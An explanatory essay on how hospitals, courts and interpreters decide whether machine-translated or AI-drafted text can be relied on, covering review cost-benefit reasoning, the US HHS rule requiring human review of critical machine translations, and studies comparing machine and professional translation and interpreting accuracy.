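# How medicine, law and interpreting decide when machine-written text can be relied on

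## What a decision to rely on machine text involves

Software now writes a good deal of the text that hospitals, courts and law firms act on, including translations, notes of medical visits, letters to patients and first drafts of legal arguments. Most of it is usable, but some is wrong, and the reader often can't tell. Medicine, law and interpreting already had rules about whose words can be relied on, and each field has had to decide how machine output fits into them.

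Suppose a nurse is sending a patient home at six in the evening. The patient reads Vietnamese and almost no English. His discharge sheet, which lists his pills and the symptoms he should come back for, was written in English, and software has just translated it into Vietnamese in a few seconds. No translator is free until tomorrow. The nurse cannot read Vietnamese, so neither of them can compare the two versions. She has to decide whether to give him the translation.

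Waits like this are ordinary. A hospital might get a professional translation within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances, but several days is more common (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*). The nurse could instead leave the sheet in English and have a certified interpreter translate it aloud into Vietnamese, which *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* describes as the best response when no written translation is available. Most US hospitals can reach an interpreter by telephone. But the patient then goes home with a sheet he can't read, having heard the instructions only once.

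Any rule for this nurse has to settle three things: how good the Vietnamese must be before a patient may take it home (the threshold); who, if anyone, must compare it with the English first (the verification duty); and whether the nurse, the hospital or the software company is responsible if the sheet gives the wrong dose (liability). These can be decided separately. For example, a regulator can set a demanding threshold for a product without requiring anyone to check individual documents, while a profession can hold the person who signs responsible for every word and set no threshold.

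### Fluent text and the people who check it

Translators work with written text, while interpreters work with speech or signing as it happens. The European Commission notes that people often confuse the two. US health regulations require a qualified translator to be proficient in writing both languages and a qualified interpreter to be proficient in speaking them (*§ 92.4 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations). A second reader can check a written translation before it is used, but a listener has usually answered an interpreted sentence before anyone could review it.

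Machine translation is written text that software has translated from one language into another without human involvement. Older translation programs only translate. Newer drafts often come from language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever they receive. These models can also summarise a document or write a letter from scratch. A plausible continuation can be false, and Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) warn hospitals in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* that these models "hallucinate", meaning that they generate false text that reads well.

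Clumsy grammar used to be a fair warning of a bad translation, but it is a much weaker one now. In an example from *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), a Spanish sentence about several small screens becomes "There were several girls in glasses." In *ELR-1000* (2025), a dataset for endangered languages of India, a cook's star fruit and fish curry becomes a dish of bamboo shoot and fish. *ELR-1000* calls this kind of output a "fluent falsehood". Nothing in the English reveals either mistake, so somebody has to read the source to catch it.

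Human review means that a competent person checks an output against its source before anyone uses it. The detection rate is the share of the output's errors that the reviewer catches. It is never safe to assume that this rate is 100%.

Translators also make mistakes. The human baseline is the error rate of qualified people doing the same task. It is the fair standard for a machine because the nurse's alternative is a busy translator, not a perfect text. Even the human translations that researchers use as answer keys contain errors. *REBEAL* (2026), which examines those answer keys, has a subtitle describing human references as "no longer the best translation". A baseline is useful only if the people and the software worked on the same kind of document, in the same language, under the same conditions.

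### How much to check

The hospital could have a translator read every sheet before it leaves the building, or read one in fifty, chosen at random, to estimate the error rate of the rest. It could also send the translator only the sheets flagged as doubtful, or check nothing.

Checking one sheet in fifty doesn't protect patients whose sheets are among the other forty-nine, but it shows the hospital how often the software makes mistakes and whether that rate is changing. Checking only flagged sheets protects individual patients only if the flagged sheets are the ones with mistakes. Writing about document work in financial firms, Ahuja (2026) argues in *The Checking Problem* that reviewers have no basis for checking less than everything if the software doesn't state its confidence in its answers. Stated confidence helps only if it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. People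 can also set a simple rule for flagging sheets, such as "every sheet that mentions a dose".

People may deliberately choose to use machine text without checking it, and for a canteen menu that is probably the right choice. Text also goes unchecked when nobody has made that choice, as when a busy nurse prints a sheet because it is available.

### When a check is worth its cost

Call *p* the probability that a document contains a harmful error, *L* the cost of the harm, *d* the detection rate, and *c* the cost of the review, including whatever the delay costs. If the nurse hands over the sheet unchecked, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If a translator reviews it first, the hospital pays *c*, and a share 1 − *d* of the errors still gets through, so the expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Subtract the second from the first, and review is worth having when

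*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.02, *L* is 10,000 dollars and *d* is 0.7. Review then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 10,000 = 140 dollars of harm per document. If a translator can review the document now for 100 dollars, the hospital should pay. If waiting for the translator keeps the patient in hospital overnight, *c* rises to many hundreds of dollars, and by the same calculation the hospital should hand over the sheet without review.

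Time spent reviewing one draft also delays every task behind it, an effect that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model as a queue in *Queue & AI*. In their model, each review delays more tasks as the backlog grows, so a reviewer who weighs this delay sensibly will let more drafts through unread and spend less time on the others when the team is overloaded.

This reasoning is much older than the software. Its best-known legal form comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (Hand, 1947), an American judge's opinion about a barge that broke loose. Under Hand's rule, an owner is liable for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the injury. The rule has no *d*, so it assumes that the precaution works. On this view, skipping a check is negligent if the burden of checking is less than the expected harm.

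Factories face a similar decision about inspecting parts. The statistician W. Edwards Deming compared the cost of inspecting a part with the cost of fixing the problem later if the part was defective. His rule was to inspect every part if the defect rate was above a break-even point, and none if it was below. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives one of his examples, from a department store. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost 500 dollars, so the break-even point was one mistake in 2,000 transactions. The actual rate was one in 1,000, so it was cheapest to check every transaction.

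The all-or-nothing rule follows from the formula because, if nobody can tell the documents in a batch apart, a check is worth the same on each of them. Checking only some of them makes sense only where *p* or *L* varies between documents and somebody can see the difference, which a flag is meant to show. Deming still wanted a little inspection in the "nothing" case, because his rule holds only while the defect rate is stable, and somebody has to keep inspecting to know whether it is.

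Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent condition for software that reads scanned invoices and bank statements. It implies that no single confidence cut-off suits every item. An account number and a line of description may need quite different treatment even when they are equally doubtful.

### What an average hides

A single *p* and a single *L* must cover very different mistakes, and an error rate that counts them all equally indicates little about how dangerous they are. On the five-point scale that Martos and colleagues used for hospital translations, the worst score goes to an error that harms the patient, such as telling a parent to check the position of the "test tube" before each feeding when the English refers to a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach. Telling a patient to expect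 "changes in poetry" after surgery, instead of changes in sensation, is an error that impairs care. Dropping "on-call" from the title of the doctor to telephone has no effect.

A score that weights errors by severity can still hide a critical one. A common scheme, which *LQM* (2026) follows, gives a minor translation error 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25, then divides the total by the length of the text. A 250-word sheet scores 90 out of 100 whether it has 25 minor errors or only one critical error. Lonkar proves that under any weighted average, a system can score better overall while doing worse on the one thing that matters most, and proposes separate limits for critical errors that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

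Differences in severity can also reverse the decision about review. Using the same invented figures, suppose that nine harmful errors in ten cost 100 dollars each in confused phone calls and the tenth costs 99,100 dollars. The average is still 10,000 dollars. Suppose also that the reviewer catches three-quarters of the 100-dollar errors but only a quarter of the expensive ones, perhaps because the expensive ones read smoothly. Overall detection is still 0.7, but review now prevents only about 51 dollars of harm per document, less than the 100 dollars it costs. The hospital still needs a different kind of check to catch the expensive errors.

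Error rates also differ between languages. Lopez and colleagues report continuing concern about accuracy in languages with little text online, including Yoruba and Quechua. If 90% of a hospital's sheets were in Spanish, with a 1% error rate, and 10% were in Yoruba, with an 11% error rate, the average would be 2%, the figure used above. But a review would be worth 70 dollars on a Spanish sheet and 770 dollars on a Yoruba one. A policy based on the average would waste money reviewing Spanish sheets, and one based on the Spanish results would leave Yoruba sheets unreviewed.

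### What the formula leaves out

Usually nobody knows *p*. If a hospital checks 100 sheets and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, by the standard calculation that Lonkar sets out. On the invented figures, review could then be worth anything from nothing to about 207 dollars a sheet, so the hospital could not tell whether it was worth a price of 100 dollars. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need to check about 2,995 items and find no errors. Even that number assumes that the items are independent, which sheets built from the same template are not.

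The terms of the formula also change as the software improves. People tend to miss rare things, so *d* may fall as *p* falls, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that highly accurate output can take more work to verify.

Some of what the patient could lose can't be measured in money. The US regulation *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (people who do not speak, read or understand English well), published in the eCFR, requires language help in health care to be free, "accurate and timely", and to protect the patient's ability to make his own decisions. For the nurse at six o'clock, accuracy and timeliness conflict. The regulation also requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical text, and that requirement does not mention cost. The patient has a right to understand his treatment even when a translator's fee exceeds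 the expected damage.

How much checking happens depends a good deal on who pays for the errors. A diner who gets the wrong soup sends it back, but a patient who gets a fluent wrong instruction follows it, and if he falls ill, neither he nor the hospital may ever connect the illness with the instruction sheet. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of *p* and give the hospital little reason to look harder. If only a tenth of the harm ever comes back to the hospital as a bill, the 140-dollar review is worth only 14 dollars to the hospital, and it will skip a check that the patient would gladly have paid for.

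Several bodies can change that calculation or overrule it. Legislatures and regulators impose duties in advance. Courts decide who bears the loss after something has gone wrong, and what they will accept in their own proceedings. Professional bodies define what a competent doctor, lawyer or interpreter does, and can discipline one who falls short. Insurers influence practice through the terms of their contracts. An insurer that refused to cover harm from unreviewed translations would give the hospital a reason to check them even if no statute required it.

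## Hospital translations: the US rule on human review

In the United States, federal law has already settled part of the nurse's problem. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, prohibits discrimination on grounds that include national origin. It applies to health programs that receive federal money, which includes almost every hospital. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has long treated a failure to communicate with patients who have limited English proficiency as national origin discrimination. In May 2024 HHS issued a new rule under Section 1557, and one clause, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), deals specifically with machine translation.

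Under this clause, a hospital that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result if any of the following is true (the quoted words are from the eCFR):

- the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English proficiency;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

The nurse's discharge sheet meets all three conditions, as would a consent form or a letter refusing to pay for a treatment. Nearly everything a hospital writes to patients about their care meets at least one, because medical prose is technical even when it is short. The rest is mostly text about the building and its routines, such as menus, parking directions and visiting hours. CHCF's *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (2026), a report from a California health foundation, likewise concludes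 that federal guidance leaves room for non-critical and administrative uses. The boundary isn't sharp. An appointment reminder contains no technical language, but a wrong date would make the patient miss the appointment, so a careful hospital would treat accuracy as essential.

The regulation has no list of documents to settle such cases, and it sets no accuracy score that software must reach. A hospital has the same duty however good its software is, and it cannot earn an exemption by testing. The clause does not set a deadline for the review or require a record of it. If a qualified translator writes the Vietnamese from scratch, nobody has to check it.

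### Why HHS did not require review of everything

HHS explained its approach in *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, a letter to health and human services organisations dated December 5, 2024. HHS described AI as a significant opportunity to make public programs more efficient, but also as a risk to the people those programs serve. It did not require human review of every machine translation because, in its view, the risk to patients' rights or safety depends on the document and the circumstances. If a text meets none of the three conditions, the hospital can use the translation unreviewed, but it should warn patients that the document may contain errors.

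The letter also covers emergencies, such as when an ambulance technician must treat someone urgently and has no other language help. HHS says machine translation may then be reasonable while somebody finds an interpreter, provided that a qualified translator checks the text as soon as practicable. HHS recommends the warning about errors for low-risk text but does not mention it for emergencies, where a mistake is more likely to hurt the patient.

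The nurse discharging a patient at six o'clock probably can't use this exception, because her patient is well enough to leave and she can reach an interpreter by telephone. Checking the translation afterwards also works better in an ambulance than at discharge. Once a patient has gone home with an instruction sheet, a correction helps only if the hospital reaches him before he follows the wrong instruction.

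She can't simply ask a Vietnamese-speaking colleague to check the sheet, either. In the same letter, HHS reminds hospitals that employees don't become qualified translators just by saying they are fluent.

Read literally, one sentence of the HHS letter conflicts with the regulation. It describes the text that needs no review as text that is not critical, or for which accuracy is not essential, or that contains no complex language. A plainly worded sentence about a drug dose would then be exempt because it contains no complex language. The regulation, however, requires review if the text is critical, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex, so a document is exempt only if none of these conditions applies. The regulation prevails, since the letter states that it does not bind the public.

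### Whether the rule still stands

The clause was still in the regulations on July 20, 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but only to the extent that they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. The department's notice of that judgment (Federal Register, 2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.201, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS announced at the same time, in June 2026, that it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against national-origin discrimination.

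On July 23, 2026, HHS announced an immediate change to a related set of regulations, those under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money. The regulations had also covered disparate impact, which is when a policy that is neutral on its face harms one group more than others. HHS ended this liability because it concluded that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. It will still consider statistical disparities as one piece of evidence of intent.

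This does not repeal the translation clause. According to LeadingAge's summary for care providers, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the changes are confined to Title VI. The clause also never depended on disparate impact. To establish a breach, HHS has to prove that the hospital used an unreviewed machine translation for a text that needed review, not that Vietnamese speakers fared worse than English speakers.

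The change matters more for a hospital that translates nothing and gives everyone the English sheet. HHS could once have challenged that policy under Title VI because of its effect on patients from other countries. It must now find evidence of intent, or rely on the general duty in Section 1557 to take "reasonable steps" to give patients meaningful access. Patients can't bring the Title VI challenge themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals have no right to sue over disparate impact under that law. In *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, the National Health Law Program similarly objects that a parallel Justice Department rule removes a tool against policies that harm people with limited English.

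A hospital could also try to use HHS's new reasoning to challenge the translation clause. Section 1557 takes its prohibited grounds from older civil rights statutes, including Title VI. If Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, the hospital could argue that HHS had no authority to write a translation duty that applies regardless of intent. The *Tennessee* court reasoned similarly when it held that HHS had read too much into Title IX, the sex-discrimination statute that Section 1557 also incorporates. We can only guess whether the argument would work for translation, but the clause looks less secure even though its text has not changed.

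California considered a stricter definition. Under Assembly Bill 1242, machine output would not have counted as a "translation" unless a qualified translator had reviewed and "appropriately" revised it before it reached its audience, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1242*. Checking it afterwards would not have been enough, and the definition made no exception for low-risk text. But the bill placed duties on state agencies, so it would not have governed an ordinary private hospital. It passed the Assembly and two Senate policy committees with no votes against. The California Legislature's *AB 1242 (Nguyen)* (2025), a committee analysis, put the cost at 8 to 10 million dollars a year, including staff, interpreting and translation. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back on August 13, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242*, and it died when the two-year session ended.

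### How often the machine and the translator were wrong

HHS wrote the clause as if a qualified translator were the safe standard. The best evidence on whether it is comes from Seattle Children's Hospital, where Martos and colleagues compared machine and professional translations of the same discharge instructions.

The researchers took 34 instructions that the hospital had issued to families between May 2023 and May 2024. Half were longer than about 243 words. Professional translators from an outside vendor translated each one into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, and so did Azure AI Translator, a Microsoft program built only for translation. They then divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators, two for each language, scored the sections without being told which version was which. The same person scored both versions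 of an instruction, so that a marker's strictness affected both equally. Where a marker was unsure whether an error mattered clinically, two paediatricians decided.

The markers scored each section out of five on fluency, adequacy (accuracy and completeness), meaning, and the severity of its errors. Errors with a severity score of 3 or below counted as clinically impactful, meaning that they were likely to delay care, impair care or harm the patient. The table shows how many sections and how many whole instructions contained at least one such error.

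| Language | Machine: sections (of 148) | Professional: sections (of 148) | Machine: whole instructions (of 34) | Professional: whole instructions (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 (7%) | 10 (7%) | 8 (24%) | 4 (12%) |
| Simplified Chinese | 77 (52%) | 29 (20%) | 30 (88%) | 20 (59%) |
| Vietnamese | 60 (41%) | 20 (14%) | 28 (82%) | 13 (38%) |
| Somali | 136 (92%) | 19 (13%) | 33 (97%) | 11 (32%) |

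The machine translations were poor in three of the four languages, and close to useless in Somali. The results for professional translations are at least as important for judging the rule, because a hospital can hand those translations out with no further check. Most of the professional Chinese translations contained an error that could affect care, as did 48 of the 136 professional translations (35%) across all four languages.

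The markers judged likely consequences, and nobody followed real patients to see what happened. The Chinese markers may have been harsher than the Spanish ones, so comparisons between languages are weak. The markers may also have recognised some of the machine translations by their style. Even allowing for these limits, the human error rate was well above zero.

For reviewed machine translations to match the professional ones in this study, a reviewer who introduced no new mistakes would have to fix 62% of the faulty Chinese sections, 67% of the Vietnamese and 86% of the Somali. The regulation is based on the assumption that review achieves something like this. Martos and colleagues did not test machine translations after review, and the evidence on how many errors reviewers catch comes from other studies.

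The machine and professional Spanish translations each had ten faulty sections, but the machine's were spread over eight instructions and the professionals' over four. Patients take home whole instructions, so twice as many families would have received a faulty sheet with machine translation. The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = .22), but a study of only 34 instructions could easily miss a real doubling.

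### Choosing how much worse is acceptable

Before researchers can say that software is "as good as" a translator, they must decide how large a shortfall they would tolerate, which is called the non-inferiority margin. Martos and colleagues set it at 0.2 points on the five-point scale. They subtracted the machine's average score from the professionals' average and calculated a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that the data leave plausible. The machine passed only if the whole interval lay below 0.2, so it could fail even with a small average difference if the uncertainty was large.

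A 2026 conference study used a margin of 0.5. Applying both margins to the Seattle intervals shows what the choice does:

| Comparison | Shortfall of the machine (95% interval) | Margin of 0.2 | Margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish adequacy | −0.02 to 0.19 | passes | passes |
| Spanish error severity | −0.09 to 0.14 | passes | passes |
| Spanish meaning | −0.04 to 0.20 | fails | passes |
| Spanish fluency | 0.23 to 0.53 | fails | fails |
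| Chinese adequacy | 0.34 to 0.64 | fails | fails |
| Vietnamese adequacy | 0.40 to 0.68 | fails | fails |

The study made 16 such comparisons, four for each language. The ten missing from the table fail at both margins, so Spanish meaning is the only result that depends on the margin. For the same translations, a hospital could announce under the wider margin, but not the narrower one, that its Spanish software preserves meaning as well as a professional does.

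That verdict was close. The interval for Spanish meaning includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference. Martos and colleagues describe the machine as inferior in Spanish meaning, but failing to show that it is good enough does not prove that it is worse. The passes are also uncertain. Spanish adequacy passed by only 0.01, and the calculation treats the 148 sections as independent even though several came from each instruction. Accounting for that would probably widen the interval and could turn the pass into a failure.

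Statistics can't determine the right margin. Martos and colleagues chose 0.2 with the hospital's language services staff, as the smallest difference they considered clinically meaningful. A hospital eager to buy the software might prefer 0.5. Families, who live with the consequences, might choose differently again. Some would accept a clumsier translation the same night rather than wait days for a better one, though Martos and colleagues warn against assuming how families weigh quality against speed.

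Any margin on an average score also allows a larger number of serious errors than it appears to. Suppose the machine matches the professionals on all but a few sections, where its severity score drops four points, from 5 (no effect) to 1 (harm to the patient). A margin of 0.2 would then allow almost one section in 20 to become harmful, and a margin of 0.5 would allow almost one in eight. The average discharge instruction in the Seattle study had more than four sections. Lonkar's separate limit on critical errors would solve this problem.

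### Newer software and easier comparisons

*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), the conference study presented to the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine in May, found much more favorable results for machine translation. It compared Google Translate and ChatGPT-4o with professional medical interpreters on 53 instructions written by emergency staff, spelling mistakes included. Both programs passed on all four measures in Chinese, and on all but fluency in Spanish and Portuguese. Clinically significant errors were about as frequent in the machine translations as in the professional ones. The interpreters who scored the translations often mistook the machine translations for professional work.

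The generous margin can't explain the Chinese result, because the Seattle machine fails in Chinese on all four measures even at 0.5. Better software probably accounts for part of the difference. The human baseline may account for another part, because the conference study compared the machines with interpreters instead of translators, and a program can match an interpreter's written Chinese but still fall short of a translator's.

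*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency instructions in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. At least 90% of sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese, with worse results in Russian, and the researchers put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less. ChatGPT-4 was generally more accurate. If one sentence in ten is inaccurate and the errors fall at random, a sheet of 15 sentences has only about a one in five chance of being entirely accurate. Most of those inaccuracies are evidently harmless, since the harm figure is much lower.

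Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, ran a smaller test of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, using the public versions from September 2024. Emergency physicians wrote four short instructions, and the programs translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The hospital's translators found potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian and Portuguese, often involving medical abbreviations. They found none from ChatGPT-4. That result is encouraging but weak evidence, because zero harmful translations out of twelve is compatible with a true rate of about 22%, even if the twelve were independent. The study compared the programs with each other but not with human translations, so it can't show whether any of them matches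 a translator.

Machine translation was already more accurate in some languages than others before any of these programs existed. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira and colleagues asked volunteer native speakers to judge translations of common discharge phrases. Google Translate was accurate for 94% of the phrases in Spanish, 82% in Chinese and 55% in Armenian.

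All of these studies tested older software than a hospital would choose in late 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and their developer has since replaced both several times. The Seattle hospital had also considered a language model, but after a trial on two instructions per language it preferred Azure AI Translator, partly because it feared hallucinations. In the later studies, ChatGPT did as well as conventional translation software or better. The Seattle error rates are therefore a poor guide to how current models perform, at least in widely spoken languages. Hospitals should still test current models the way the Seattle study did, by comparing them with professional translators and reporting each language separately.

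Customising a translation tool with a hospital's own documents does not guarantee better translations. The Seattle team gave Azure AI Translator between 216 and 1,917 of the hospital's translated documents in each of three languages. Bilingual staff judged that this improved only the Vietnamese translations. The vendor did not offer customisation for Somali, where the need was greatest.

### The cost of waiting for a translator

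The main objection to the rule is that a patient can't benefit from a translation that arrives after he has gone home. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. The other 92% got an English sheet or nothing in writing, so for them machine translation should be compared with that rather than with the work of a careful professional.

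The shortage predates the rule. Martos and colleagues take their figure of several days for a normal translation from a 2019 article. But the rule restricts the quickest way to relieve the shortage, and it gives hospitals an awkward incentive. A hospital breaks a specific requirement if it hands out an unreviewed Vietnamese sheet, but at most the looser duty to take reasonable steps if it hands out the English one. A cautious lawyer would recommend the English sheet, and the July 2026 change to Title VI makes that advice even safer.

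If the hospital withholds the translation, the patient may still use machine translation, since he can photograph the English sheet and have his phone translate it. That translation comes from a program the hospital did not choose and has not tested, and nobody will review it before or after he reads it.

The strength of the objection depends on the language. In Somali, 33 of the 34 machine translations in Seattle had an error that could affect care. A family would probably be safer with the English sheet and an interpreter's explanation than with one of those translations. In Spanish, the machine made such errors in eight instructions and the professionals in four, so holding a sheet back for several days is much harder to defend. The regulation treats the two languages alike. None of these studies compared patients who received an unreviewed translation with patients who received the English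 sheet, so they don't settle the matter.

Developers already use several fast automatic checks to score translations. Lammert (2026), in *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, reports on a University of Colorado study that compared such scores with clinicians' judgements of Spanish discharge instructions. Many of the scores count the words a translation shares with a reference version. The researchers found that the scores often failed to detect wrong medication instructions or the omission of warnings about when to return. If "take with food" becomes "do not take with food", every word of the original is still there, so the score stays high. The researchers advise hospitals to use automatic scores to choose between translation programs and to have people review high-risk content.

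Reviewing translations before patients arrive is a more promising answer. Of the 34 Seattle instructions, 27 consisted entirely of template text, which the hospital reuses for many patients. A translator can review a template once, and the hospital can then print it at any hour without making patients wait. If a review costs $100 and the template serves 500 patients, the review costs 20 cents per patient. The researchers skipped repeated diagnoses when they chose their sample, so templates could make up an even larger share of all the sheets the hospital hands out. Other hospitals may rely on templates less. CHCF also reports efficiency gains from pilots of AI in language services at Children's Hospital Los Angeles and Contra Costa Health System.

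That leaves the text a doctor writes for one patient, such as a changed dose or an unusual warning. Nobody can review it in advance, and it may be the most important line on the sheet. If the nurse's hospital has prepared its templates, she can give her patient a reviewed Vietnamese sheet for his condition at six o'clock. She can then have an interpreter explain the doctor's additions by telephone and send a written translation of them once a translator has checked it.

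## Live interpreting in hospitals

When a nurse phones an interpreter to explain a changed dose to a Vietnamese-speaking patient, the patient hears the interpretation before anyone can check it. The federal clause on machine translation covers only text. It provides for review by a qualified translator, which has no equivalent for speech.

A hospital that uses a machine interpreter can still choose which conversations the machine handles, monitor them as they happen, and bring in a person when a conversation goes wrong. These safeguards all depend on somebody noticing a danger or a mistake, which is hard for the two people talking because neither understands the other's language.

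### How human interpreters qualify

Hospitals already rely on unreviewed interpreting every day. Because they can't check what is said, their main safeguard is to vet the interpreter. US health regulations define a qualified interpreter as someone who is proficient in both languages and follows the profession's ethics, including confidentiality. The interpreter must also be able to interpret accurately and impartially, with any specialist vocabulary, without changing, omitting or adding anything, and while preserving the speaker's tone.

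The definition doesn't specify a test score or require certification. The Certification Commission for Healthcare Interpreters, one of two national certifying bodies, examines candidates on medical terminology and ethics and, for some languages, on interpreting itself. Candidates pass by reaching a scaled score. A pass shows that an interpreter is competent to practise, but a hospital can't derive a baseline human error rate from the exam rules.

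Much of an interpreter's competence lies in handling problems during a conversation, so the interpreter is in effect also the reviewer. According to *Guidance For Healthcare Organizations* (2024), from the US council for health care interpreters (NCIHC), qualified interpreters monitor and correct their own output. They interrupt to clarify unintelligible or contradictory remarks, and make sure both sides know they are doing so. They also watch the listener for signs of confusion, and speak up if the patient is in immediate danger.

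### How often interpreters make mistakes

The standard measurements come from Glenn Flores and colleagues, who recorded visits by Spanish-speaking families to US children's services and counted the errors in the transcripts. Their 2012 study covered 57 emergency visits: 20 with professional interpreters, 27 with untrained ones such as relatives or staff, and 10 with none. According to the summary in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, 12% of the errors in visits with professionals could have had clinical consequences, compared with 22% with untrained interpreters and 20% with no interpreter. Among professionals, the figure was 2% for those with more than 100 hours of training and 12% for the rest.

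These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how many dangerous errors a visit contains. An earlier Flores study, from 2003, found an average of 31 errors per visit, of which 63% had potential clinical consequences, or about 20 per visit. That study covered only 13 visits and mixed hospital interpreters with untrained ones. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a systematic review, lists some of the errors from the 2003 study. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies, and one told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic, into her child's ears to treat an ear infection.

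Newer figures for untrained interpreters are no more reassuring. In *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a 2019 emergency department study, raters judged about half of all errors important enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The range from 22% to about half is probably due partly to who was interpreting and partly to how strictly the raters judged. It is too wide to treat any one of these figures as the human error rate.

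### Google Translate takes an interpreter's test

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tests interpreters' language performance, and in early 2023 researchers adapted its method to test Google Translate. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues, 2025) describes five sessions of about three hours, each for a different language. A professional interpreter played the parent of a child with a fever and a respiratory infection, and a clinician who also spoke the language played an English-speaking doctor. They worked through 109 short passages of conversation, using the app on a phone.

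The app displayed a transcript of the speaker's words, then the translation, and then read the translation aloud. If the speaker saw a mistake in the transcript, they stopped and repeated the passage up to twice. The study's main score counts every passage that was interpreted correctly, including those that needed repeating. Readers can also use the article's counts to calculate the share of misinterpretations that speakers caught.

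| Language | Correct first time | Correct after repeats | Misinterpretations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 76.1% | 93.6% | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| French | 86.2% | 95.4% | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Urdu | 79.8% | 83.5% | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| Arabic | 91.7% | 94.5% | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Mandarin | 84.4% | 87.2% | 5 of 17 (29%) |

Spanish had the worst score on the first attempt, but its final score was close to the best because the speakers caught most of the mistakes. Mandarin scored well above Spanish on the first attempt but had a lower final score. Twelve Mandarin passages were wrong and no one stopped the conversation to correct them, compared with two in French.

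Whether the doctor or parent can spot an error depends on whether the software fails at transcription or translation. When the app misheard the English "little one" as "Italy won", the doctor could see the wrong words on the screen. When it transcribed a French parent correctly but translated "he's pretty congested" as "he is really pissed off", the French transcript showed no error. A parent who reads no English can't see the mistake, and the doctor doesn't know what the parent said. In Urdu, Arabic and Mandarin, the app translated congestion as a traffic jam.

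Some wrong translations are absurd enough to be noticed. An Urdu-speaking parent's "2 or 3 extra" diapers became "between one and 2000 diapers", and any doctor would ask again. The Mandarin errors with numbers are more worrying because the app was liable to confuse four and ten, particularly with a Taiwanese accent, and either number is believable in many medical answers.

The test was also easier than a real visit, because the participants were health professionals who could read the transcript and knew they were supposed to check it. Accuracy fell when people spoke a regional dialect of Arabic or Chinese. The app was also less accurate when translating into English than out of it, and a doctor taking a history relies mainly on translation into English. It got half of the Urdu passages with medical terms wrong at the first attempt. However, the software is now nearly four years old, and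 one session per language is a small sample. The results are better evidence of the kinds of error to look for than of how often current products make them.

### Whether a human pass mark suits a machine

Brandenberger and colleagues report no pass mark. Suppose the hospital had required 90%. Google Translate would pass in Spanish, French and Arabic on the score after repeats, but only in Arabic on the first attempt. A buyer would need to know which score the vendor was quoting, and whether its staff would read the screen and repeat themselves in practice.

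The argument for using the human standard is that the machine is doing the human's job, and interpreters might not meet a stricter standard. Brandenberger and colleagues suggest that Google Translate might make fewer errors than people, citing the 31 errors per visit. But that figure can't be compared with the Toronto result, because it counts individual errors in real visits, while the Toronto test counted misinterpreted passages in a simulated one.

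An exam tests a small part of what a candidate can do, and the examiner assumes that the rest is similar. This is reasonable for people. Someone who can interpret a conversation about bronchiolitis will not mistake a baby's congestion for a traffic jam, so no examiner needs to test for it. But a program can translate the hard term correctly and fail on the easy one. In the Toronto test, the program mistranslated the French sentence about congestion until the speaker dropped the word for "really".

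An interpreter who confuses two words puts her own patients at risk, but if a widely used program makes the same mistake, it can recur in every hospital that uses the program. The vendor can correct it everywhere at once, but an update can also introduce new errors, so a pass applies only to the version that was tested. Human interpreters also make mistakes that a translation program is unlikely to make. For example, one interpreter in the 2003 study told a mother not to answer personal questions.

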